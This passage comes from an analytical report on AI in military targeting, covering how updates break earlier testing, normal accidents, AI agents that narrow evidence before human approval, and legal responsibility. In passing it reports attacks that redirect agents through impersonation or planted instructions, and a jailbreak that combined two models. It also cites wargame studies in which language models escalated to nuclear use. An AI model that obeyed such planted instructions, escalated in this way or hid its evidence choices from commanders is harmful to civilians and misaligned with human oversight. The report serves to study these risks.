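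Littlewood and colleagues also prove that engineers who are certain a new system is better will still be too optimistic if they start from their beliefs about the old system and then add the new test results. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a fault that makes it wrong in 10% of strikes, and that without the fault it hardly ever errs. A hundred strikes without an error would practically rule the fault out. Now suppose an update reduces the fault's effect from 10% to 1%. The model is safer, but the remaining fault is harder to detect. A model with the milder fault has a 37% chance of getting through a hundred strikes without an error, so after such a run there is still about a 27% chance that the fault is there.

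An organisation may not recognise that it has made an important change. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), which works through procurement scenarios, warns that programme teams may treat a substantially different model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks the new model needs.

Some systems change without an update. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that the usual methods assume test results remain valid until somebody declares a change. This assumption fails for AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps and may keep a memory of what they have done. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the situation from one watch to the next. It gives the relieving officer both sensor observations and its own earlier inferences, without marking which is which. The agent's version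 number has not changed since the test, but the agent now acts on a memory that the testers never saw.

The paper collects several ways of testing such systems in service. Testers can run the same task many times to learn how much the results normally vary, and so tell a real change from noise. They can also keep a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly feed it a sample of live data. If its answers begin to differ from those of the system in the field, something has changed, though the comparison does not show which is right. Richard and colleagues conclude that narrow claims about a limited task can still be justified, but not broad claims about a whole system. They infer this from how agents work and from civilian research, and have not tested any military system. Their review also leaves out older kinds of machine learning, such as simple image classifiers, whose memory does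 not change between updates.

### Systems that passed their tests separately

A targeting chain's behaviour can change even if each part still passes its own test. Suppose the supplier of a detector adjusts it so that objects that used to score 0.7 now score 0.8. The new version finds more launchers and passes its test. Another company's program ranks the detections and treats 0.8 as nearly certain. Nobody has changed that program, so nobody retests it, and weak detections start to appear near the top of the list. If the number of detections to review also rises from 200 to 400 a day, analysts with 20 working hours between them will have three minutes for each instead of six. Neither company's test would have covered the analysts' time.

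Richard and colleagues describe a planning system in which separate agents plan supplies, strikes and surveillance. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same troops. Staff officers used to discover such conflicts by talking to one another, and the new system has removed those conversations. The paper also cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt with two language models. An attacker who used either model alone got unsafe results less than 3% of the time, but combining the two raised the figure to 43%. The experiment shows that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, though the 43% figure does not carry over to a targeting staff because it comes from a deliberate attack on civilian models.

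Testing the whole chain would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five components with four versions each can form 1,024 different systems. Ukraine has 400 types of drone and more than 70 AI systems. If only a tenth of the possible drone and AI pairs make sense, there are still more than 2,800 to test, and updates would require further testing.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

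The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how good their parts and operators are. He called these "normal accidents" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

Complex interactions and tight coupling together produce such accidents. When interactions are complex, failures in different parts of a system combine in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot understand at the time. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of the book, explains that in a tightly coupled system, a process that has begun must finish within a certain time, so there is little chance to stop and think. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways. A university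 is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over from an absent teacher and correcting a bad decision can wait until next week.

*Book Review*, an essay on Perrow's book, describes a dilemma for managers. Operators need to act promptly on their own judgment when interactions are complex, but tight coupling requires central control because one operator's actions immediately affect the others. A targeting staff faces the same dilemma. An analyst who sees something odd should be free to stop a strike, but the strike may be part of a schedule that ties together tankers, escorts and hundreds of other attacks.

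*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to a particular use of AI has to show which interactions mattered. The detector and the ranking program described above would fit the theory if the target were a launcher about to drive away. Minab fits less well because the known failures there were mostly simple. The target was also a building, which could not move, so the time pressure came from the pace of the campaign.

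Other researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. The psychologist Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley began this work partly on US Navy ships, according to Vanderbilt University. Karl Weick, another leading researcher in this field, says in a passage quoted in *Organizing for Reliability* that Perrow's proposal "encouraged counterpoint". These researchers think safety depends heavily on what people at every level do each day, such as reporting small failures before they grow. If they are right, complexity makes accidents more likely but not inevitable.

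Targeting staffs could copy many of these habits, but they often lack the feedback that an aircraft carrier's crew gets. Everyone on a carrier knows within seconds whether a plane has landed safely, and if it hasn't, the crew have a strong personal interest in finding out why. Without such feedback, years of experience may give a targeting staff confidence but little skill at avoiding such errors.

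A long period without known errors can even make an organisation more careless. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies an idea from research on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, in which people at NASA came to accept a known risk because earlier flights had survived it. Similarly, a staff that skips a check and hears of no harm will find it easier to skip the check again. Yet a staff that hits the wrong target once in every 200 strikes on average has a 22% chance of seeing no errors in 300 strikes, even if every error that occurs is detected.

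Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both normal accident theory and high reliability theory, partly because the debate between them confuses reliability with safety. For example, the Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab seem to have worked reliably, flying exactly where their operators sent them, and a less reliable missile might have killed fewer people.

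### A simulation of people and AI learning together

People also change as they work with a system, and their changes can interact with those in the software. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulated an operator and an AI model that learn from each other. The pair have an hour to plan a cyberattack that would shut down a coastal city's air defences for 60 minutes. They must assess proportionality by weighing the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. The attack could also cut hospital data links and disrupt shipping controls.

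The simulation follows six quantities: the operator's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding of the situation, the operator's trust, the authority that the AI receives and the operator's mental workload. Each affects some of the others. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values, such as 0.50 for expertise, 0.40 for trust and 0.20 for the AI's authority, and set the uncertainty of the environment at 0.35. One equation governs how fast the AI's authority changes:

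change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

With shared understanding at its starting value of 0.25, the last two terms cancel out and authority grows at a rate of 0.18.

For about the first half hour, both sides learn, the AI gains authority and the expected advantage slightly outweighs the expected harm. Then trust collapses too fast for the model's built-in oversight to reduce the AI's authority gradually, and the AI loses it abruptly. The expected advantage falls sharply while the expected harm stays high. The advantage outweighs the harm for only 44% of the hour, so the planners would have to delay, change or call off the attack. A commander who looked at the assessment after 20 minutes might have approved an attack that failed the same assessment 20 minutes later.

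Maathuis and Cools attribute the breakdown to high uncertainty, but they give uncertainty the same value, 0.35, at the start and at the breakdown. The reversal therefore seems to come from the feedback between trust and authority rather than from a new outside event. This usefully illustrates how a team can look stable and then fail suddenly. However, part of the result follows from the questionable assumption that military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has. Disabling an air defence network should be worth about the same whoever planned it.

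The paper reports one scenario and uses no data from real staffs. Running the simulation with thousands of different starting values would show whether the breakdown is typical or depends on the values the paper chose. Evidence from real teams would be better, and Maathuis and Cools cite a little. In one experiment, people and robots worked together in a simulated urban search and rescue. Structured joint learning helped people understand their robot partners, but the teams did not necessarily perform better.

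## AI agents in planning and targeting

In the simulation by Maathuis and Cools, the AI gained authority as the operator came to trust it. People can also give software authority through the way they set it up. An AI agent, for example, receives a goal and chooses the intermediate steps itself, so nobody has to approve each one.

### From one answer to many choices

Suppose an officer asks Maven's language model which launchers have moved in the past week. The officer chooses the question and when to ask it, and the model answers from the detections it receives. If the officer instead tells an agent to find any launcher that threatens a nearby port, the agent divides the goal into smaller tasks. It might send a drone to look at a long vehicle beside a warehouse, search intercepted messages for the name of the street, and retrieve a note that a launcher stood nearby last month. It might never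 check building permits, which would have shown that a construction firm was using a crane there. Once its evidence passes some standard, the agent reports the vehicle as a launcher.

Since the officer gave the order, the agent has decided what to look for, which sources to rely on, what to keep from earlier work and when to involve a person, without any further decision by the officer. Analysts on a targeting staff used to make most of these choices.

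*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how such an agent works. A language model plans a step, uses a tool such as a database or a sensor, examines the result, and repeats this until it judges that it has reached the goal. It keeps a record of past steps. If radar measures a truck at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures one at 38, the agent can infer that both are following the same truck, although no programmer wrote a rule for that pair of sensors. The agent can also look for things that nobody specified in advance, which older systems could not do. If a commander announces in mid-operation that one of several trucks may hold a hostage, the agent could search every camera feed for the colour of the hostage's clothes.

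### The argument that judgment moves upstream

Davidovic, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that the features that make agents useful also take judgment away from people. An agent has initiative, so it can send another sensor or accept weaker evidence instead of asking an officer. It interprets rules as well as data, so even if programmers write a rule about when to call a human, a language model may have to work out what the rule requires. It pursues a goal by setting sub-goals, which may drift from what the commander meant. Because its memory changes, it may also respond differently to two situations that look identical to an officer. The officer can't easily tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

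Since states have not settled how much human judgment the use of force requires, Davidovic proposes that, at minimum, human judgment must be part of an ordinary explanation of why a strike happened. Why a force hit one vehicle and not another usually depends on the data and how somebody combined and analysed it. If an agent did that work, its choices make up most of the explanation. Davidovic concludes that agents that merge intelligence or manage a battle in lethal operations cannot meet this requirement now or in the foreseeable future, but does not rule out agents in other military work.

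Davidovic argues that an AI agent can shape a targeting decision even when a person approves the target. The argument uses the example of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was seen near a murder scene and that the suspect has the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor files the charge, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake.

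Davidovic also argues that judgment during design and testing is not enough, because an agent that keeps revising its plan can end up far from anything its developers intended. A supervisor could not follow all the agent's choices in real time either, and would need another AI to summarise them, which would also involve interpretation by that AI.

The prosecutor example shows that approval is inadequate when the approver can't check anything outside a file that someone else assembled. It doesn't rule out arrangements that would let the approver do so. Prosecutors always depend on the police for evidence, as commanders depend on analysts, and we don't usually say that they exercise no judgment. This prosecutor could have asked about an alibi, and a defence lawyer could have found the video. Davidovic's minimum also counts against some older practices, since an officer who clicks "accept" every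 few seconds explains little about a strike, whatever kind of software prepared the list.

Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and argues instead that governments should stop relying on human judgment where it can't work. In those cases, Davidovic argues, a final sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" and distracts from other safeguards.

### What an approval gate can reveal

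Engineers could instead try to confine agents. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, describe how Brazil's navy, army and air force might do this. A coordinating agent would divide each request among specialised agents, each with access to only some data and tools. Their permissions would depend on the kind of work:

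| Work | What the agents may do |
|---|---|
| Administrative | Combine logistics, finance and maintenance data fairly freely, but only to write reports and analyses |
| Strategic | Produce analyses and scenarios for generals and the defence ministry |
| Operational | Combine data from a whole theatre and propose courses of action to its commander |
| Tactical | Read live sensor data, but only to give alerts and suggestions |

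A person would have to approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems, and no agent could carry out an attack.

Confinement addresses real dangers, including attacks on groups of communicating agents. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which such attacks, for example by impersonating one of the agents, succeeded up to 100% of the time when the agents lacked adequate safeguards. In their design, agents therefore accept instructions only from authenticated sources in the chain of command. This would make it harder for an enemy to redirect an agent by planting an instruction in a message the agent is likely to intercept.

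But by the time the agents reach the gate, they may already have assessed threats and ranked targets by criteria the command has set, and these are the steps that Davidovic worries about. Limiting an agent's data can even make some mistakes more likely, because an agent without access to building permits cannot find out about the crane.

The design also requires each recommendation to include a chain of evidence leading back to its sources. This is a clear improvement on a screen that shows only the word "launcher", because an officer could check whether the intercepted message really mentions a launcher, or whether three reports all came from one informant. But the chain contains only what the agent used, so it would not show the permits the agent never opened. Braga and colleagues would measure traceability as the share of recommendations with complete evidence chains. By that measure,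 the police officer's file could score 100%, since every statement in it was true and had a source.

Reviewers would learn more if the gate also listed the evidence the agent rejected, the searches that found nothing and the relevant sources it left unopened. The list could be too long to read under time pressure, and somebody would have to decide which unopened sources were relevant. Analysts could also redo a random sample of the searches without seeing the agent's file. If an agent made 500 recommendations a day, checking one in 50 would take ten searches.

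The proposed architecture would also record how often officers overrule the agents and how long they take to approve a recommendation. A low overrule rate alone would not show whether officers were checking the recommendations, but approval times of four seconds would suggest that they were not. The architecture has no prototype, so there is no data yet. Braga and colleagues acknowledge that agents become less reliable on long tasks as errors accumulate, so they also want checks during those tasks.

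### "Losing the Loop"

Armed forces may never face a single decision about whether to hand over judgment. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a two-part essay from the US National Defense University, argues that autonomy grows in steps and that people's role changes with each one. The second part sets out five levels, summarized in the table.

| Level | What the software does | What people do | Main risk | What people need |
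|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns and recommends | Decide directly | Too much confidence in the output | Active checking |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and makes predictions | Decide, with some reliance on the ranking | Too few options considered | Questions about the model's assumptions |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Watch and intervene | Passive watching | Fixed points for review |
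| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within set missions | Design and authorise beforehand | Unclear responsibility | Built-in limits and accountability |
| 5. High | Adapts and acts in complex settings | Oversee strategy from a distance | Escalation and loss of clear command | Testing before use and limits in doctrine |

People exercise judgment when they act at the lower levels, but at the higher levels they exercise it earlier, when they design and authorise the system. Annett and Giordano think the danger comes more from people becoming less engaged than from autonomy itself. They also warn that commanders may judge a strike's effects through the same data systems that led to it, as happened when staff recorded a crane as a destroyed launcher.

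The levels resemble the changes in Ukraine's drones, where each step left the operator with a little less to do. Agents are harder to assign to a level. An agent that only recommends targets belongs at level 1 or 2 because a person makes the decision, but it may have taken dozens of steps by itself before recommending anything. The level depends on what the software may do to the outside world, so it is a poor measure of how much judgment went into the recommendation. The essay presents no data of its own. It mentions early deployments in which software narrowed the options before people reviewed them, but does not name any.

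Its remedy, called SYNTHComm, includes auditable decision logs and mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past set thresholds. Annett and Giordano go further in the Breaking Defense opinion article *Synthesized Command & Control*. They call the rule that a human must approve every lethal strike "as obvious as it is wrong", because software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets by then. Requiring approval at every earlier step would be too slow, so they would build the commander's intent into the software. In their notation, A(*f*) describes an agent's behaviour, from slow-changing aims to quick reactions, and a weighting function W(*f*) strengthens or weakens each part to produce the behaviour S(*f*) that people allow.

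They are right about the timing, but the notation includes no method for turning an order such as "stay away from schools" into weights. If a language model did the translation, it would again be interpreting the commander's intent. Even a perfect translation would not have saved the school in Minab, because the target database did not list it as a school.

### What forces use and what they have announced

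Supporters expect agents to let smaller staffs plan faster. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen's CSIS report funded by the Pentagon's AI office, concludes that small staffs using agents produce better options more quickly than large traditional ones. The report still calls for officers who can check recommendations and take over if networks fail. Even *Agentic Warfare*, a paper by the supplier Scale AI, accepts that lethal functions need more human judgment than logistics or planning, and that US doctrine has not caught up with the technology.

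Scale AI is a main contractor for Thunderforge, a planning project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Anduril and Microsoft also take part. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (2025), by a critic of agentic warfare, quotes the unit's aims as "AI-assisted planning capabilities, decision support tools, and automated workflows". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of promotional material for a Scale AI e-book, reports that US commands for the Pacific and Europe were using the technology to plan missions and build simulations by October 2026.

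Scale AI advertises a 36% cut in planning time in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. *Media Monitor* attributes the figure to an unnamed research organisation and applies it only to mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require. The work was reportedly at least as good as that of control groups. If mission analysis takes a quarter of all planning time, cutting it by 36% shortens the whole process by only 9%.

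Agents come closer to choosing targets in Agent Network, one of the seven projects in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy. According to the Department of War's June launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. The department stresses that Agent Network does not select targets autonomously. A commander does choose among the options, but agents that reduce thousands of possible targets to five options have excluded the rest before the commander chooses.

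The announcement promises testing during development and fielding, but gives no results and no example of a strike that the agents supported. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence official from outside the project who says many Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents. The official calls tracking each agent's performance a major challenge and expects governing them all to be nearly impossible.

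The clearest evidence that the military uses AI agents comes from work other than targeting. During the Iran war, technical experts at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, built dozens of prototype apps alongside its operators, according to DefenseScoop's *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026). The command's AI office described some of them as AI bots. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the Army's cyber command is using more agents in network operations, though a protection team made up entirely of agents is still only planned. In another project, the Army wants agents to take defensive action automatically. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), an Army official worries that enemies could attack the agents,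 leaving the network more exposed than before.

Other projects have funding but no public record of use. Special Operations Command is paying for a prototype that would help plan joint campaigns, according to DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026). In January the Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that turns plain-language orders into tasks for autonomous vehicles. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, a research testbed in which leaders can direct agents by drawing on a shared map.

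Davidovic warns about a use of AI agents that armed forces are funding and launching but have not shown in public. The main example is a hypothetical language-model agent at the centre of Lattice, Anduril's battle-management platform. Davidovic acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Lattice has one.

### Language models in simulated crises

If agents prepare options for commanders, what their underlying models tend to recommend matters. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as leaders of invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated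 conflict between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

In a 2025 study, Payne and Alloui-Cros had AI models play the prisoner's dilemma, an abstract game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they did much worse as a result.

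Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, each side announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a simulated accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

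| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats or beyond | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are less precise than they look, because each model's results come from only 14 plays, two of them in a match against itself. Gemini's 7% represents one game, in which it deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing.

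Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use with a different method. The researchers, from CSIS and Scale AI, gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose nuclear use itself less than 2% of the time.

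Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the gap arises because Payne's study counts nuclear use per game, while the other counts it per answer. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of nuclear use in each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28% of such games. The remaining gap, from 28% to 64%, probably reflects the game's design, in which a conflict builds up over many turns and one side always wins. A model playing to win may behave differently from one advising a military staff.

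There are other reasons not to infer real conduct from these results. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same tasks, so we don't know whether experts would have done better. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, partly addresses this by comparing the models' actions with records of real crises from 1945 to 2015. Fixed options can also distort the answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a small sample, models chose it in 19% of the answers about escalation. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, which could make the same model more or less cautious.

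*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* goes too far when it infers from Rivera's study that a model might ignore a supervisor's orders. The models in that study played the decision-makers, so the result does not show how they would respond to an order to hold back. The paper's claim that no existing method can verify that a model will not escalate is better supported.

For a planning staff, the most relevant finding may be that the models often answered the same question differently. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency did not guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on these questions, also chose nuclear use most often. Staff who question a model directly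 can repeat the question to see how much the answers vary. But an agent that settles a similar question partway through a task may answer it only once and build the rest of its plan on that answer. The officer asked to approve the plan would then not learn that another run could have led to a different one.

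## Who is responsible when many hands shape a strike

An officer who approves an AI agent's plan has the same legal duties as one who approves a plan drawn up by human staff. The law of war binds people and states, whatever tools they use. Its main rules for attacks concern distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction means attacking only military objectives, enemy fighters and civilians who are taking part in the fighting. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the steps attackers must take to verify their targets and spare civilians. These duties are fairly clear, but it can be hard to say who failed to meet them when a strike has passed through a dozen people and several programs.

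### What attackers have to check

The standard list of precautions is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. As Quéguiner (2006) explains in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that aim to avoid harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least.

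The duty to verify is a duty of effort, so attackers who check properly and still get it wrong have not broken it. But in Quéguiner's reading, forces must use the most effective means reasonably available, look for more information if they are in doubt, and check again if time has passed since they planned the attack. If an analyst suspects that the vehicle by the warehouse is a crane, the staff should send a second drone if one is free, but an army without drones does not have to buy one.

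Much depends on what "feasible" means. Some states explained their reading when they joined the Protocol, in declarations reproduced by WIPO, a UN agency that keeps a treaty database. Austria declared that the information "actually available at the time" is decisive. Belgium's declaration also refers to information that it was "feasible for him to obtain". A commander whose file wrongly lists a school as a barracks could rely on Austria's wording more easily than on Belgium's, under which it could also matter what a quick search would have found.

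Software can make more checks feasible, for example by comparing a target with recent images in seconds. A commander who uses the time saved to strike more targets will find it harder to argue that there was no time to check. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett warn in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that states are instead putting proportionality first, accepting a certain level of civilian harm before doing the slower work of verifying the target. Verification should come first, because an estimate of acceptable harm for destroying a launcher is worthless if the vehicle is actually a crane.

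Setting up the software may also count as a precaution. Marta Bo, a legal researcher, argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that planners can choose which datasets a targeting platform uses and have it flag old records. Bo thinks failing to do this correctly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. It is less clear that an engineer who chose a setting months earlier "plans" an attack. But Quéguiner writes that a chain of decisions has as many levels of liability as it has links, and he includes intelligence services that supply unreliable information.

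### Which states the rules bind

About 175 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party either. The Protocol therefore does not apply as a treaty to the war that the United States and Israel began with Iran in 2026.

States outside the Protocol are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the rules on conducting hostilities are part of customary law as well as the Protocol, and that they also apply in civil wars. Quéguiner regards the duty to verify targets as older than the treaty. States outside the Protocol do, however, have more freedom over how they review new weapons.

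### When a changed system needs a new review

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a state studies or develops the weapon and also applies when it buys one. Buchan (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that fewer than 20 states are known to carry out such reviews. The United States and Israel are among them, but the United States conducts its reviews as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Buchan thinks the Geneva Conventions' general duty to ensure respect for the law still requires every state to carry out a narrower review before fielding a weapon.

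Whether Article 36 covers decision support depends on how "means" is defined. Buchan uses the word for equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. By this definition, Lavender and the Gospel need a review because they help people identify targets, but navigation software does not. Maven would also need one, but the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it would review Maven only if the software counted as an integral part of a weapon. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. People do interrupt that chain in Maven, so the human approval that is supposed to make the software safe could also be a reason not to review it.

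States also disagree about when a changed system counts as new. Buchan would require another review only after a material change. A program that defends a state's own networks would need another review if it gained the ability to attack the enemy's, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service, and Britain says any change in a system's use or capability will lead to a further review.

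A small technical change can be material. Lowering the minimum score for displaying a target, as the engineer did in the drilling-rig example, might take a minute and put hundreds more false targets in front of analysts. Few engineers would think to ask a lawyer about it. A series of updates can also add up to a material change even if none of them is material alone, so reviewers should compare each version with the last one they approved, which may be several versions old.

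Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), compare buying some military AI to buying a service, because the supplier keeps changing the system. A single review before purchase is a poor fit for such a system. Suppliers may also hold most of the test data, and contracts can make that data hard to share. Goussac and Liivoja want states to focus less on whether a system is a "weapon" and more on which of its functions the law regulates, which seems the better approach for targeting software.

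Even thorough reviewers cannot determine in advance whether a particular strike will be lawful, but they can set conditions for using a weapon. Buchan imagines an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather, but much less well at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist for deciding when to use it. The checklist will help only if it reaches the people who operate the vehicle and someone updates it when the software changes.

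### Many hands and the responsibility gap

People can know what the law requires and still find nobody it seems fair to blame. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, which arises when so many officials contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for it. In the drilling-rig strike, each person's lapse was fairly small, but together the lapses led to three deaths.

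In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described another difficulty, which he called the responsibility gap. We usually hold people responsible for what their machines do because they can predict and control it. But if a machine learns from experience, its maker and its user may both be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias argued that nobody then has enough control to be responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, the commander could not foresee its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

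The two problems call for different remedies. In the problem of many hands, several people may have acted carelessly, and good records can help separate their contributions. In Matthias's case, even a perfect record might show that everyone acted reasonably.

Blame is also only one part of responsibility. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no explanation to the public, or nobody with enough awareness, ability and motivation to prevent the harm. An army could punish an officer in secret without explaining the decision to the public. The fourth gap matters most to people who live near possible targets, because it exists before anyone has died.

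### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which instead protects the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. After ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but Elish objected to accounts that focused on those mistakes and neglected how automation had left the pilots unprepared to take over. An officer who approves hundreds of correct labels and then one wrong one is in a similar position.

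In the armed forces, rank can make this worse. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* describes a "moral car wash" in which senior leaders say they lacked knowledge or control, so blame falls on those below them. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that dividing responsibility among designers, engineers, officers and politicians becomes a way for all of them to evade it.

### Does command already cover the machine?

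Filler nevertheless denies that AI by itself creates a responsibility gap, and attributes any gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". A US Navy captain can lose command if negligence causes the ship to collide with another while the captain is asleep, because the captain was supposed to build a crew that could act responsibly unsupervised. Filler argues that commanders likewise remain responsible when they delegate work to software. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) agrees that armed forces assign responsibility through command, and criticises the debate for focusing on direct control of the machine.

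This answer works well for deciding who should lose their job, but less well for deciding who has committed a crime. In criminal law, command responsibility usually means that a commander knew, or should have known, about subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, and an operator whom it misled may not have committed one either, so there may be no subordinate's crime for which the commander is responsible. Commanders can still be guilty of crimes they order. The example of the captain matters mainly because a navy can dismiss someone without proving a crime, and armed forces could apply the same standard to targeting.

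Another answer is to hold the institution responsible. A state can apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures even if no individual deserves punishment. This suits cases such as the Minab strike, where much of the fault seems to have been in how databases and reviews were organised. But taxpayers pay the compensation, while the people who organised them that way may have moved to other posts.

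Naming someone in advance reduces that weakness. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australian defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function, forbids transferring that accountability to a technology, and requires a record of each transfer between officers. Investigators can use this record to find out who was in charge when an engineer changed a threshold. But if the named officer has no power to delay a release or refuse an update, the policy only creates another crumple zone.

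The most direct reply to Matthias is that people choose to use unpredictable machines. Filler argues that using a system is neither ethical nor lawful in a setting where nobody can reliably understand how it will behave. A commander who cannot predict a detector's error rate in a town can still know that the rate is unknown, and is to blame for using the detector there anyway.

That reply covers most of the gap, but it has limits. Filler also points out that commanders who refuse a promising but less proven system may be accepting deaths it would have prevented. A force might also test a system well, use it within its limits and still kill someone through an error nobody could have foreseen. This would be an accident, much like one caused by a faulty shell from a well-tested batch. Those who share Sparrow's view may find such an accident intolerable when a machine has selected the victim,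 but they would then be objecting to the kind of weapon, and finding someone to blame would not answer that objection.

### The people who connect software to its users

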